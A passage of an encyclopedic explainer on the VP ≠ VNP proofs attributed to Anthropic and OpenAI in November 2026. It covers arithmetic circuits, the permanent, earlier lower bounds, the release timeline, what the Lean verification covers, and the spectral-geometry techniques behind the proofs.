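# The Anthropic and OpenAI proofs that VP ≠ VNP, posted hours apart on 23 November 2026

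## Valiant's conjecture and why it stood for 47 years

VP ≠ VNP is a theorem of algebraic complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute a polynomial. Leslie Valiant conjectured it in 1979. It means, roughly, that some polynomials that can be written as a sum of exponentially many simple terms cannot be computed in a small number of steps. The standard example is the permanent, a close relative of the determinant. On 23 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic, and hours later its competitor OpenAI, posted proofs that their AI models had written and a computer had checked. Two years earlier, Bürgisser (2024) had called the conjecture "widely open" and the holy grail of the field in *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory*.

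### Circuits, VP and VNP

An arithmetic circuit computes a polynomial in steps, each of which adds or multiplies two variables, constants or earlier results. Its size is the number of steps. It can subtract by multiplying by −1 and adding, but it cannot divide. A circuit can use an intermediate result any number of times, which can greatly reduce the number of steps. For example, a circuit can compute x⁸ from x by squaring three times, whereas a formula, which can use each intermediate result only once, needs seven multiplications.

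Complexity theorists study growth, so they work with families of polynomials, one for each n, such as the determinants of n × n matrices. VP is the set of families whose number of variables, degree and smallest circuit size all stay below some fixed power of n. Degree needs its own limit because a circuit can reach degree 2ⁿ with only n squarings. The circuits for different n need not be related, as *A primer on the closure of algebraic complexity classes under factoring* (2025) points out. A lower bound therefore has to rule out small circuits that use a different trick for each n, as well as those built by a single general method.

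VNP consists of the families that one can write as

$$f_n(x)=\sum_{e\in\{0,1\}^m} g_n(x,e),$$

where the family $g_n$ is in VP and m, the number of bits in e, is at most polynomial in n. Each term is cheap to compute, but there are 2ᵐ of them. Every family in VP is also in VNP, since the sum may have just one term. Valiant conjectured that the converse fails.

Proving Valiant's conjecture requires showing that some family in VNP needs circuits of superpolynomial size, meaning that the size eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. Many people expect more than this to be true. *Exponential lower bound via exponential sums* (2026) stresses that an exponential lower bound would be a much stronger claim, and that VP and VNP could differ even if the permanent had circuits of subexponential size.

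### Two formulas that differ only in their signs

You can form a product from a square table of numbers by picking one number from each row, never using a column twice, and multiplying the picks together. The permanent is the sum of these products over all possible ways of picking. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half the products.

For the matrix with rows 1 2 and 3 4, there are two ways to pick one entry from each row and column, with products 1 × 4 = 4 and 2 × 3 = 6. The determinant is 4 − 6 = −2 and the permanent is 4 + 6 = 10.

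An n × n table has n! ways to pick, but the determinant can be computed without going through them all. Gaussian elimination subtracts multiples of one row from another, which leaves the determinant unchanged, until only zeros remain below the diagonal. This takes about n³ operations. In the example, subtracting three times the first row from the second gives the rows 1 2 and 0 −2, and the determinant is still −2. The permanent changes from 10 to −2, so this method does not work for it. Elimination also uses division, which a circuit cannot do, but other methods avoid division and need about n⁴ steps, so the determinant is in VP.

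For the permanent, the fastest known algebraic methods rest on a formula that Herbert Ryser published in 1963. It deletes every possible set of columns, multiplies the row sums that remain, and adds the results with alternating signs. In the example, deleting nothing gives (1 + 2)(3 + 4) = 21, deleting the first column gives 2 × 4 = 8, deleting the second gives 1 × 3 = 3, and deleting both gives 0. Then 21 − 8 − 3 = 10. If the bit $e_j$ records whether column j is gone, the formula reads

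$$\mathrm{per}(X)=\sum_{e\in\{0,1\}^n}\ \prod_{j}(1-2e_j)\ \prod_{i}\sum_{j}(1-e_j)\,x_{ij}.$$

This has exactly the form that the definition of VNP asks for, so the permanent is in VNP. It also has 2ⁿ terms. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026), which uses the same 2 × 2 example, worked out rough costs, leaving out constant factors:

| Size of table | Products in the definition (n!) | Determinant (about n⁴ steps) | Permanent, by Ryser's formula (about n² × 2ⁿ steps) |
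|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 3,628,800 | 10,000 | about 100,000 |
| 20 × 20 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 160,000 | about 420 million |
| 30 × 30 | a 33-digit number | 810,000 | about 970 billion |

### Why one polynomial stands for the whole class

Valiant proved that the permanent is complete for VNP. This means that every polynomial in a VNP family can be written as the permanent of a matrix of polynomial size whose entries are variables and constants. In the version Bürgisser presents, if g has a formula of size less than s, then the sum of g over all values of its bits is the permanent of a matrix with 6s rows.

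The proof treats a matrix as a network, with the entry in row i and column j as the weight of an arrow from point i to point j. Each product in the permanent corresponds to a covering of all the points by separate closed loops. It is fairly easy to build a network whose permanent is g, but the sum over bits is harder. Suppose one bit labels several arrows. When the bit is 1, a covering may use any of these arrows, and when it is 0, a covering may use none. Adding the two cases therefore counts a covering twice if it uses none of these arrows and once otherwise. To reproduce this count, the construction adds a small side network for each bit, with two coverings for the case where none of the arrows is used and exactly one for every other selection. A gadget of three extra points ties each arrow in the side network to its partner in the main one, so that a covering uses both or neither.

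Bürgisser remarks that a gadget with the same properties for the determinant would have shown that VP = VNP, but that the equations it would have to satisfy have no solution.

The permanent is VNP-complete, so polynomial-size circuits for it would give polynomial-size circuits for everything in VNP. VP ≠ VNP is therefore true exactly when the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits.

The gadget does not work in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, because it contains ½, which does not exist there. These systems are said to have characteristic 2. In them −1 equals 1, so the signs in the determinant make no difference and the permanent equals the determinant, which is easy. Valiant's conjecture still makes sense in characteristic 2, but another polynomial must take the permanent's place. One candidate is the Hamilton cycle polynomial, which keeps only those products whose arrows form a single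 loop through all n points. Valiant proved it complete over every field, that is, every number system that allows division, such as the rational or the complex numbers. Whether VP ≠ VNP holds over a given field depends only on the field's characteristic. A proof that deals only with the permanent leaves characteristic 2 open.

The conjecture can also be stated without mentioning computation, in terms of how large a matrix must be for its determinant to equal the n × n permanent. The permanent of the 2 × 2 matrix with rows a b and c d is the determinant of the same matrix with b changed to −b. In 1913 George Pólya asked whether sign changes could also turn larger permanents into determinants, and Gábor Szegő showed within the year that they cannot. A larger matrix does work, because Valiant showed that any polynomial with a formula of size s is the determinant of a matrix with roughly s rows,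 whose entries are variables and constants. For the n × n permanent, Bruno Grenet found a construction of size 2ⁿ − 1. This is optimal for n = 3, where it gives 7, and *The determinantal complexity of the 4*4 permanent is 15* (2026) shows that it is also optimal for n = 4.

The "permanent versus determinant" question is whether this size grows faster than every polynomial. Superpolynomial growth is a slightly weaker claim than Valiant's conjecture. VP ≠ VNP implies it, but it only separates VNP from VBP, a class inside VP for which the determinant is complete. Small circuits can be converted into formulas of size about $n^{\log n}$, so proving VP ≠ VNP from determinants would require growth beyond $n^{c\log n}$ for every constant c.

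### The relation to P versus NP

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Valiant's classes VP and VNP are algebraic analogues of these, although VNP is closer to counting solutions than to finding one. If a table has a row for each worker and a column for each job, with a 1 wherever the worker can do the job and a 0 elsewhere, its permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. A computer can quickly decide whether any such assignment exists, but Valiant proved, also in 1979, that counting the assignments is as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem.

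The known implications run from Boolean complexity to algebraic complexity. If NP problems have no polynomial-size circuits of ordinary logic gates, which is a strong form of P ≠ NP, then VP ≠ VNP. The argument is easy over the field with two elements. Bürgisser proved a similar implication for the complex numbers in 2000, assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Anyone hoping to prove this form of P ≠ NP therefore had to prove VP ≠ VNP too, which is much of why complexity theorists cared about Valiant's conjecture.

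VP ≠ VNP is not known to imply P ≠ NP, so the theorem does not settle P versus NP. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), posted on the blog Computational Complexity the day after the announcements, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that the theorem's true Boolean counterpart would be that logic circuits of polynomial size and depth about (log n)² cannot solve these counting problems. That is a weaker statement than NP having no polynomial-size circuits, and VP ≠ VNP does not imply even that. An arithmetic circuit must compute the right polynomial, which means being correct for any numbers, while a logic circuit only has to be right on 0s and 1s and can manipulate the bits in ways that addition and multiplication do not allow. As an example of the difference, Fortnow noted that trying random numbers is enough to find out whether an arithmetic circuit in VP computes anything other than zero, but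 finding out whether a logic circuit with just two layers ever outputs "true" is already NP-complete.

### Lower bounds before November 2026

For decades, the best lower bounds for unrestricted circuits barely exceeded the trivial ones. In 1973 Volker Strassen showed that computing the n powers $x_1^d,\dots,x_n^d$ takes at least about n log d multiplications. Setting all n powers equal to 1 gives a system of equations with $d^n$ complex solutions. By Bézout's theorem, a circuit with s multiplications can only describe a system with at most $2^s$ isolated solutions. Ten years later Walter Baur and Strassen extended the bound to single polynomials, such as a sum of powers. They showed that a circuit for one polynomial can be turned into a circuit for all of its partial derivatives that is larger by only a constant factor. The derivatives of a sum of powers are again powers, so Strassen's earlier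 bound applies to them.

In 2024 Bürgisser wrote that these were still the only nonlinear bounds for unrestricted models, and that nobody could prove a bound of order n² log n for the permanent. Just reading the n² entries of an n × n table takes roughly n² steps. In August 2026 an internal model at OpenAI improved the bound slightly. OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science* reports that circuits for the permanent need on the order of n² log log n steps, and formulas need on the order of n⁴/log n. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson picked the circuit bound as the result that excited him most. Anthropic's *A super-cubic lower bound for the formula size of the permanent* gives the same bound for formulas. None of these bounds was close to superpolynomial.

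Researchers had made somewhat more progress on the determinant version of the question. In 2004 Thierry Mignon and Nicolas Ressayre proved that the n × n permanent needs a determinant of size at least n²/2. They compared the ranks of matrices of second derivatives. At a suitable point where the permanent is zero, its matrix has full rank, n², while the corresponding matrix for a determinant of size m has rank at most 2m. *A Quadratic Lower Bound on Determinantal Complexity* (2026) notes that the bound, though quadratic in n, is no larger than the number of variables.

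The best lower bound stayed quadratic for about two decades, until OpenAI's model produced a cubic one in a manuscript dated September 2026. OpenAI released it in October with hundreds of other papers, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selective catalogue, lists it as number 108. *Cubic lower bounds for the permanent in odd characteristic* (Sheshadri, 2026) explains the proof and extends the result from the complex numbers to every odd characteristic. The proof first restricts the permanent to a smaller set of variables, where its zero set is a smooth surface with no corners or self-crossings. The number of variables is still proportional to n², and the degree is still proportional to n. The proof then shows that any polynomial with a smooth zero set needs a determinant whose size is at least proportional to the number of variables times the degree, which here gives n³. This did not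 settle the conjecture, which required a bound that grows faster than every fixed power of n.

Researchers had more success with weaker circuits. In 2021 Nutan Limaye, Srikanth Srinivasan and Sébastien Tavenas proved superpolynomial lower bounds for circuits of every constant depth, which have a fixed number of layers and gates that can add or multiply many inputs at once. Before that, the best bound even for three layers was slightly less than cubic, according to *Improved Low-Depth Set-Multilinear Circuit Lower Bounds* (2022). As *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) explains, the 2021 result implies that the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits of constant depth, and Michael Forbes later extended this to all fields.

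Shallow circuits matter more in algebra than in Boolean logic, because any circuit of size s for a polynomial of degree d in n variables can be converted to one with four layers and size about $2^{\sqrt{d\,\log(ds)\,\log n}}$. A large enough lower bound for four-layer circuits would therefore have proved the conjecture. The 2021 bounds are too small, and there is reason to doubt that the same method could give large enough ones. They were proved for the product of many matrices, which has small circuits if more layers are allowed. The method therefore shows that shallow circuits are weak, but does not distinguish hard polynomials from easy ones. Ran Raz's superpolynomial bound for multilinear formulas, another restricted model, has the same flaw, because it applies equally to the determinant, which also has small circuits. *Succinct Hitting Sets and Barriers to Proving Algebraic Circuits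 Lower Bounds* (2017) observed that all known methods had this flaw, and asked whether it was unavoidable for such methods.

The most ambitious attempt to get past it was Geometric Complexity Theory, or GCT, which Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni launched in 2001. They proposed using the symmetries that distinguish the permanent from the determinant. GCT aims to prove a stronger statement than Valiant's, that small circuits cannot even approximate the permanent arbitrarily closely. This adds less difficulty than it might seem. *Boundaries of VP and VNP* (2016) notes that the known lower bounds for computing the permanent exactly also hold for approximating it. The stronger statement also turns the problem into geometry. The polynomials that m × m determinants can approximate form a geometric shape, and the task is to show that the permanent, multiplied by a power of an extra variable to give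 it the right degree, lies outside that shape.

The original plan was to find a certificate in representation theory, which breaks down the functions on such a shape into basic building blocks according to its symmetries. If some type of block occurred for the permanent but never for the determinant, then the permanent could not lie inside the determinant's shape. In 2016 Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova proved that no such blocks exist once m is at least n²⁵, so certificates of this kind could never rule out a determinant of polynomial size. The result did not end the programme, because one can still compare how often each type of block occurs, but those counts are much harder to compute. In the end, Anthropic's proof used essentially no algebraic geometry, as Fortnow remarked on Computational Complexity.

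### What a Lean check covers

Both companies delivered their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof against a formally stated theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that Lean requires every step, "no matter how trivial", which rules out the gaps that human referees can miss. Lean cannot check whether the formal theorem means what people take it to mean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean code can also omit a paper's main theorem, as it did for about 38 of the roughly 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with such code, though OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. For VP ≠ VNP, the reader has to check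 which fields the theorem covers and compare the formal definitions of circuit, size, VP and VNP with the ones above, especially their limits on degree. If the formal VNP admitted polynomials of exponential degree and the formal VP did not, the two classes would differ for a trivial reason, and Lean would still accept the proof.

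## What each company posted, and when

Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Anthropic posted its files in a repository called formal-math, and OpenAI in one called math. Each release has a paper for human readers and a proof in Lean.

### The timeline

On GitHub, people can prepare changes to a repository on a separate branch, then merge them into the main branch, which visitors normally see first. GitHub records the time of the merge. 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, gives the merge times as 05:43 for Anthropic and 09:30 for OpenAI, both on 24 November Beijing time, a gap of 3 hours 47 minutes.

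Both merges happened on the afternoon of 23 November in California, where both companies are based, but they fall on different days in UTC. The time difference explains why 张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report in China's Science and Technology Daily, dates both releases to the 24th, while OpenAI's folder name contains the date November 23. 张 puts the gap between the releases at about four hours.

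The files may have been public before they were merged, because anyone can read any branch of a public repository. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, linked to Anthropic's paper on a separate branch called vp-vnp. A reader of the Czech site Root.cz, miho, in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, linked to a copy on the main branch. Aaronson's link does not show that the separate branch was public first, because he posted it more than 25 hours after the merge and a merged branch stays in place until someone deletes it. If Anthropic published the branch early, the gap between the two releases was longer than the merge times suggest. For a six-hour gap, the paper must have been readable by about 19:30 UTC, or 11:30 a.m. in California.

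| UTC | US Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 23 November, 21:43 | 23 November, 13:43 | Anthropic merges its paper and Lean proof |
| 24 November, 01:30 | 23 November, 17:30 | OpenAI merges its paper and Lean proof |
| 24 November, 23:17 | 24 November, 15:17 | Aaronson publishes a post about both proofs |

### The two packages

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) describes Anthropic's package in detail, and 凤凰网 describes both companies' packages. In the table, Ω means "at least some constant times", and the bounds are for the n × n permanent.

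| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Title of the paper | VP ≠ VNP over every field | VP and VNP are different |
| Length of the paper | 70 pages | 30 pages |
| Length of the Lean proof | about 73,000 lines, in 324 files | about 440,000 lines |
| Author given on the paper | Claude, Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Model | an internal research version of Claude | an unnamed internal model |
| Lower bound on circuit size | exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) | exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))) |

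OpenAI's paper is less than half as long as Anthropic's, but its Lean proof is six times as long. Line count is a poor guide to a proof's difficulty because it also depends on coding style and on how much background existing libraries provide. Both Lean proofs are much shorter than Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released a few days earlier, which has 17 million lines.

Anthropic's paper lists no human author. According to Faisal, the company says the model discovered the result, wrote the paper and produced the Lean proof, while Anthropic researchers helped improve the presentation. This is a smaller human role than Anthropic described for the Riemann hypothesis, where its mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Claude. The paper's bibliography has more than a hundred entries, from a 1918 paper by Hardy and Ramanujan to a recent manuscript by OpenAI.

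OpenAI has disclosed less about its model than Anthropic has. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) notes that OpenAI does not say whether the model belongs to the GPT series. The site also doesn't mention how the model and OpenAI's staff divided the work.

Neither company says how long its model ran. The press accounts also give no prompts, computing costs or numbers of failed attempts. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much direction people gave the models, or whether each proof took hours or weeks. By contrast, 凤凰网 reports that Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis from 6 October to 16 November. Both companies had also disclosed more about other results in September. Anthropic published the running time of its Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem and the number of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI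 gave the running time for its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and said it finished the project and its Lean check on 6 September.

### What the Lean proofs certify

The central theorem of Anthropic's paper, as Faisal reports it, is that for some constant c and all large m, every arithmetic circuit for the m × m permanent needs more than

$$m^{\,c\,(\log m)^{1/3}}$$

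steps. The exponent grows without limit as m grows, so the bound is superpolynomial, as Valiant's conjecture requires. Since m equals $e^{\log m}$, the bound is the same as $e^{c(\log m)^{4/3}}$, which is the form in the table. In the same notation, OpenAI's bound has the exponent $c(\log n)^{1/4}$. It grows more slowly but is also superpolynomial. Stated this way, with c unspecified and m only "large", neither theorem gives a minimum number of steps for a table of any particular size, such as 30 × 30.

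These bounds for the permanent hold in every characteristic except 2. Anthropic's paper also proves its bound for the Hamilton cycle polynomial over every field, including those of characteristic 2. This result justifies the phrase "over every field" in the paper's title.

Both papers extend their bounds to border circuits, which approximate a polynomial arbitrarily closely rather than computing it exactly. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers only exact circuits. That is enough to prove VP ≠ VNP, because Valiant defined both classes by exact computation. OpenAI's bound for approximation, the kind of result sought in Geometric Complexity Theory, is proved only in the paper, not in Lean. Faisal says that the Lean files in Anthropic's package verify the steps of the proof, but doesn't specify whether they include the border bound.

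Aaronson predicted that people who deny AI's abilities would cite differences like this, such as unused Lean code or Lean that "deviates slightly from the natural-language version", and declare the proofs wrong. The Lean code omits a border bound, but that gives no reason to doubt the theorem it does prove.

Lean accepts a proof when its kernel, a fairly small program that checks each logical step, finds no error. A bug in the kernel could in principle let a false proof through, so programmers have written other kernels that can check the same proof independently. Comparator, a tool in Lean's package index, can run one of these, called nanoda, in addition to the built-in kernel. It takes two pieces of code, a "challenge" that contains the statement to be proved and a "solution" that contains the proof. People who want to know what has been proved can read the short challenge and the definitions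 it uses, and let the computer check the long solution.

Faisal says Anthropic's repository automatically runs a second checker. Anthropic's proof has also passed an external check by three independently built verifiers, according to miho, who does not name them. For OpenAI's proof, miho mentions the Lean code but no external check.

Checking the proof with additional kernels makes a logical error even less likely, but it doesn't show whether the formal theorem is the one Valiant conjectured. Anthropic acknowledges in its repository that no human mathematician has checked the proof and that only AI readers have judged whether the formal statement matches the paper. In an explainer updated on 25 November, Naru News wrote that people still had to confirm that the Lean text means the same thing as the conjecture, and to review the paper. The first task is much smaller. Aaronson thought the Lean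 proofs certified the results well beyond the level a journal would normally demand.

### After the release

Some of the first accounts, including those by Faisal, Naru News and Fortnow, covered only Anthropic's proof. In *VP ≠ VNP*, the first detailed explanation by a complexity theorist, Fortnow went through the definitions, the bound and the outline of the argument, and called the proof the most important result of the year in computational complexity "for now". Aaronson covered both proofs on the same day and thought their techniques looked similar, though he stressed how little he had understood so far.

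Later accounts credited both companies. On 29 November Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch wrote in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both proved the theorem. On 3 December *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, used the phrase "dual proofs" in a headline. 张 reports that Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, told New Scientist that the advance went far beyond mathematicians' existing techniques. Gur added that how widely the new methods apply still needs study.

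According to miho, OpenAI posted nine more papers to its repository on 24 November, including a proof that the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 2.25. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI says in its update log that it had the VP ≠ VNP result on 6 November.

Faisal reports that Anthropic, by contrast, presents its repository as an unmaintained research artifact and accepts no outside contributions. Anyone who finds a mismatch between the paper and the Lean code will therefore have to publish the correction elsewhere. Aaronson, Fortnow and Gasarch reported no errors in either proof.

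## How the two proofs work and where they differ

The most detailed outside account of the two proofs is *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026), by Huanyi Zhou of Tsinghua University, who had worked on related mathematics before the announcements. It rederives the separation of VP and VNP with tools from OpenAI's follow-up papers and relates this derivation to both original proofs. Zhou had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol write the manuscript, and takes full responsibility for the mathematics. Fortnow and Aaronson published shorter descriptions.

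### The two theorems

Take a field in which 1 + 1 ≠ 0, and let L(n) be the size of the smallest arithmetic circuit that computes the n × n permanent over that field. Anthropic's theorem is that there are constants c > 0 and n₀ such that

$$L(n)\ \ge\ 2^{\,c\,(\log n)^{4/3}}\qquad\text{for all } n\ge n_0.$$

OpenAI's theorem has the same form, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Logarithms in this section are to base 2, but another base would only change c.

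The constants are fixed before n, so c cannot shrink as n grows. L(n) is the minimum over all circuits, including those that use arbitrary field elements as constants. The bound also holds for every large n, which is more than VP ≠ VNP requires. For the conjecture, it is enough that for each power of n, the circuits must exceed that power at one value of n. One of Zhou's derivations proves only this, using a family of polynomials that are zero except at selected values of n.

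In characteristic 2, −1 = 1, so the permanent equals the determinant, and the Hamilton cycle polynomial takes the permanent's place. For a 3 × 3 table, the permanent has six products. The Hamilton cycle polynomial keeps only $x_{12}x_{23}x_{31}$ and $x_{13}x_{32}x_{21}$, whose arrows run 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 and 1 → 3 → 2 → 1. It drops products such as $x_{11}x_{22}x_{33}$, in which every arrow returns to its starting point. In general, (n − 1)! of the n! products remain. This selection does not depend on signs, so the polynomial still differs from the determinant in characteristic 2.

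On 24 November OpenAI posted a stronger bound in a follow-up paper. According to Zhou, the new bound replaces $(\log n)^{5/4}$ with $(\log n)^2/(\log\log n)^2$ and applies to the Hamilton cycle polynomial and, outside characteristic 2, to the permanent.

### How large the bounds are

If the unspecified constant c is 1, Anthropic's bound is $n^{(\log n)^{1/3}}$ and OpenAI's is $n^{(\log n)^{1/4}}$. At $n = 2^{1000}$, where $\log n$ is 1000, Anthropic's bound is $n^{10}$, or $2^{10{,}000}$, and OpenAI's is about $n^{5.6}$, or $2^{5{,}623}$. Aaronson notes that the best known circuits for the permanent have size roughly $2^n$. The table gives all of these as powers of $n$.

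| n | Anthropic, 23 November | OpenAI, 23 November | OpenAI, 24 November | Best known circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ = 256 | n^2 | n^1.7 | n^0.9 | n^32 |
| 2⁶⁴ | n^4 | n^2.8 | n^1.8 | n^(3 × 10¹⁷) |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | n^10 | n^5.6 | n^10.1 | n^(10²⁹⁸) |
| 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | n^21.5 | n^10 | n^56.6 | n^(2 × 10³⁰⁰⁶) |

With c = 1, Anthropic's bound first reaches n², the number of steps needed just to read the table, at n = 256, and OpenAI's does so at n = 65,536. A table with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows would have far more entries than the universe has atoms, so the bounds matter for the theory of how the amount of computation grows with n, but not for any practical calculation.

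The lower and upper bounds are still very far apart. The theorems of 23 November don't rule out circuits of size $n^{\log n}$ for the permanent, which is superpolynomial but far smaller than 2ⁿ. OpenAI's bound of 24 November falls just short of excluding this size.

### The polynomials behind both proofs

Zhou reports that both proofs use graph state sums, which are polynomials built from a network of points and edges. Neither proof works directly with the permanent. Each edge takes one of q possible labels, and each point has its own variable for every combination of labels on the edges that meet there. Choosing a label for every edge therefore selects one variable at each point. The polynomial is the sum, over all possible choices, of the products of the selected variables.

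For a triangle with labels a, b and c on its edges, the polynomial is

$$\sum_{a,b,c} X_{ab}\,Y_{bc}\,Z_{ca}.$$

This polynomial is the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of the matrix product XYZ. Matrix multiplication is therefore the simplest interesting case, and larger graphs give harder polynomials.

State sums are in VNP, because one can write the labels in binary and sum over the bits. Valiant's completeness theorem then transfers a lower bound to the permanent. Suppose that a state sum with N variables needs circuits of size $2^{(\log N)^{4/3}}$ and is a special case of the m × m permanent, where m = N². Any circuit for this permanent also computes the state sum, once the right variables and constants are put in, so it must be at least as large. Since log N is half of log m, the bound for the permanent is

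$$2^{\,(\log m)^{4/3}/\,2^{4/3}}.$$

The exponent remains 4/3, and only the constant drops, by a factor of about 2.5. The same reasoning works for the Hamilton cycle polynomial, including in characteristic 2.

### Why ordinary matrix rank is not enough

If you divide the variables of a polynomial into two groups, you can write the polynomial as a sum of products g × h, where g uses only variables from one group and h only variables from the other. For state sums and similar polynomials, the number of products needed is at least the rank of a matrix of coefficients, which is easy to calculate. Many earlier proofs of lower bounds use ranks of this kind.

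A high rank does not by itself mean that a polynomial is hard. Zhou gives products of inner products as an example. Take four lists x, y, u and v of 1,000 variables each, and consider

$$(x_1y_1+\dots+x_{1000}y_{1000})\,(u_1v_1+\dots+u_{1000}v_{1000}).$$

A circuit can compute the polynomial (x₁y₁ + … + x₁₀₀₀y₁₀₀₀)(u₁v₁ + … + u₁₀₀₀v₁₀₀₀) in 3,999 steps. The rank of its coefficient matrix depends on how the variables are split into two groups. If the x and y variables are in one group and the u and v variables are in the other, the rank is 1, because the polynomial is one factor from each group multiplied together. If the x and u variables are in one group and the y and v variables are in the other, the rank is 1,000,000.

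A circuit can mix many such divisions. If it has s steps and computes a state sum on k points, its output can be split into pieces, one for each way of dividing the points into two groups that are not too unequal in size. Each piece has rank at most about s across its own division, but its rank across other divisions can be huge. Since there can be almost 2ᵏ divisions, a proof needs a measure that is small for every piece and large for the whole sum. Zhou writes that the companies' separations all require controlling many divisions at once in this way.

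### Strassen's asymptotic spectrum

In the 1980s Volker Strassen developed a theory of such measures to study matrix multiplication. It concerns tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of indices. A matrix is a tensor with two indices, and the coefficients of a state sum form a tensor with one index for each point. A spectral point is a rule φ that assigns each tensor a nonnegative number and satisfies four conditions:

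- φ(S ⊗ T) = φ(S) φ(T), where S ⊗ T contains every product of an entry of S and an entry of T.
- φ(S ⊕ T) = φ(S) + φ(T), where S ⊕ T places S and T in separate blocks of a larger array.
- φ(S) ≤ φ(T) whenever one can obtain S from T by applying a linear map to each index separately.
- φ gives the value q to the diagonal tensor with q ones.

The asymptotic spectrum is the set of all spectral points. Matrix rank across a fixed division satisfies all four conditions, so it is a spectral point.

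Strassen proved that these rules determine which conversions between tensors are possible for large numbers of copies. If φ(S) ≤ φ(T) for every spectral point φ, then one can convert many copies of T into the same number of copies of S, with an overhead that becomes negligible as the number grows.

Zhou calls the logarithm of φ(T) the price of T. Two points can be linked by sharing a one-bit label, and the price of this link behaves like a distance. Joining a link from i to j with a link from j to l produces a link from i to l, so the price of the direct link is at most the sum of the other two prices. One can therefore picture a spectral point as an arrangement of the points in space.

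The triangle shows how an arrangement gives a lower bound. Put its three points at the tips of a tripod whose arms have length 1. The tips are 2 apart, so the three edges have a total length of 6. A bit shared by all three tips then has value 8/3, but the fourth condition requires this value to be 1. Dividing 6 by 8/3 gives a total value of 9/4, so multiplying q × q matrices takes at least about $q^{9/4}$ steps, whereas matrix rank gives only q². The hard part is proving that the tripod gives consistent values to all tensors, which OpenAI did in its papers of 24 November. Gasarch gives the exact statement in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026): any arithmetic circuit for multiplying n × n matrices, even one that can divide, needs at least $n^{2.25}/2$ multiplications or divisions.

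Strassen's theory measures rank, but a circuit can be much smaller than the rank because it can reuse results, as in the inner-product example. The theory must therefore be changed before it can bound circuit size. On the Computational Complexity blog, Fortnow writes that Anthropic used "a variant" of the spectrum, but he doesn't define it. Zhou's version places the two ends of each edge separately in space and compares values across all divisions.

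### Anthropic's rank argument

Fortnow describes Anthropic's proof as a split into two cases, one using a rank argument and the other a diagonalization. Zhou adds that Anthropic's paper uses a "Flat hypothesis", and that a theorem from OpenAI's follow-up papers supplies it. The theorem is that ordinary Euclidean space gives consistent values to all tensors. When such values exist, one can prove a lower bound by the following steps, which are Zhou's version for the kind of graph that Anthropic's paper also uses.

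1. Take an expander, a graph with k points in which each point has only a few edges but every balanced division cuts a number of edges proportional to k. Give every edge a label of w bits.
2. Assign every edge its own direction, at right angles to all the others. Put the two ends of the edge at opposite points of a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, so that each bit on the edge has price 2.
3. Take one of the pieces into which a small circuit splits the state sum. Move all edge ends on one side of its division to a point y near the origin, and all the others to the opposite point z. The price changes by at most the total distance moved, counted once for each bit. After the move, the piece is a matrix of rank at most about s, so its price is at most log s times the distance between y and z.
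4. Choose the direction of y to make the total distance as small as possible. If a division does not cut an edge, both ends go to the same point, and any gain for one end is a loss for the other. Only the cut edges contribute.
5. Compare the price of the whole sum with the prices of its pieces. If every balanced division cuts at least r edges, then, up to smaller terms,

$$\log s\ \ge\ w\sqrt r-\sqrt{M\mu k}.$$

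Here M is the total number of bits on all edges, and μ, the penalty for a single bit shared by all edge ends, is at most about $\sqrt{\log k}$.

The square root of r comes from Pythagoras' theorem. If a division cuts 100 edges, their directions are 100 arrows of length 1 at right angles, which add up to an arrow of length 10, so the main term is 10w. A rank argument for a single division would have given 100w. The main term is smaller here because the argument handles all divisions together. The term after the minus sign accounts for the large number of divisions. It grows only like $\sqrt w$, while the main term grows like w, so the main term outweighs it when the labels are long enough. It is enough for w to be a large multiple of $k\sqrt{\log k}$.

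For a polynomial with N variables, Zhou obtains

$$s\ \ge\ 2^{\,c\,(\log N)^{3/2}/(\log\log N)^{1/4}}.$$

This is stronger than the bounds of 23 November, so the companies' original estimates must have been looser. In Zhou's setting, log s is about $w\sqrt k$ and log N is about w. Zhou's formula would give the companies' exponents of 4/3 if the labels needed $k^{3/2}$ bits and 5/4 if they needed k² bits, but the papers' estimates may instead have been looser at other steps.

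### Anthropic's diagonalization

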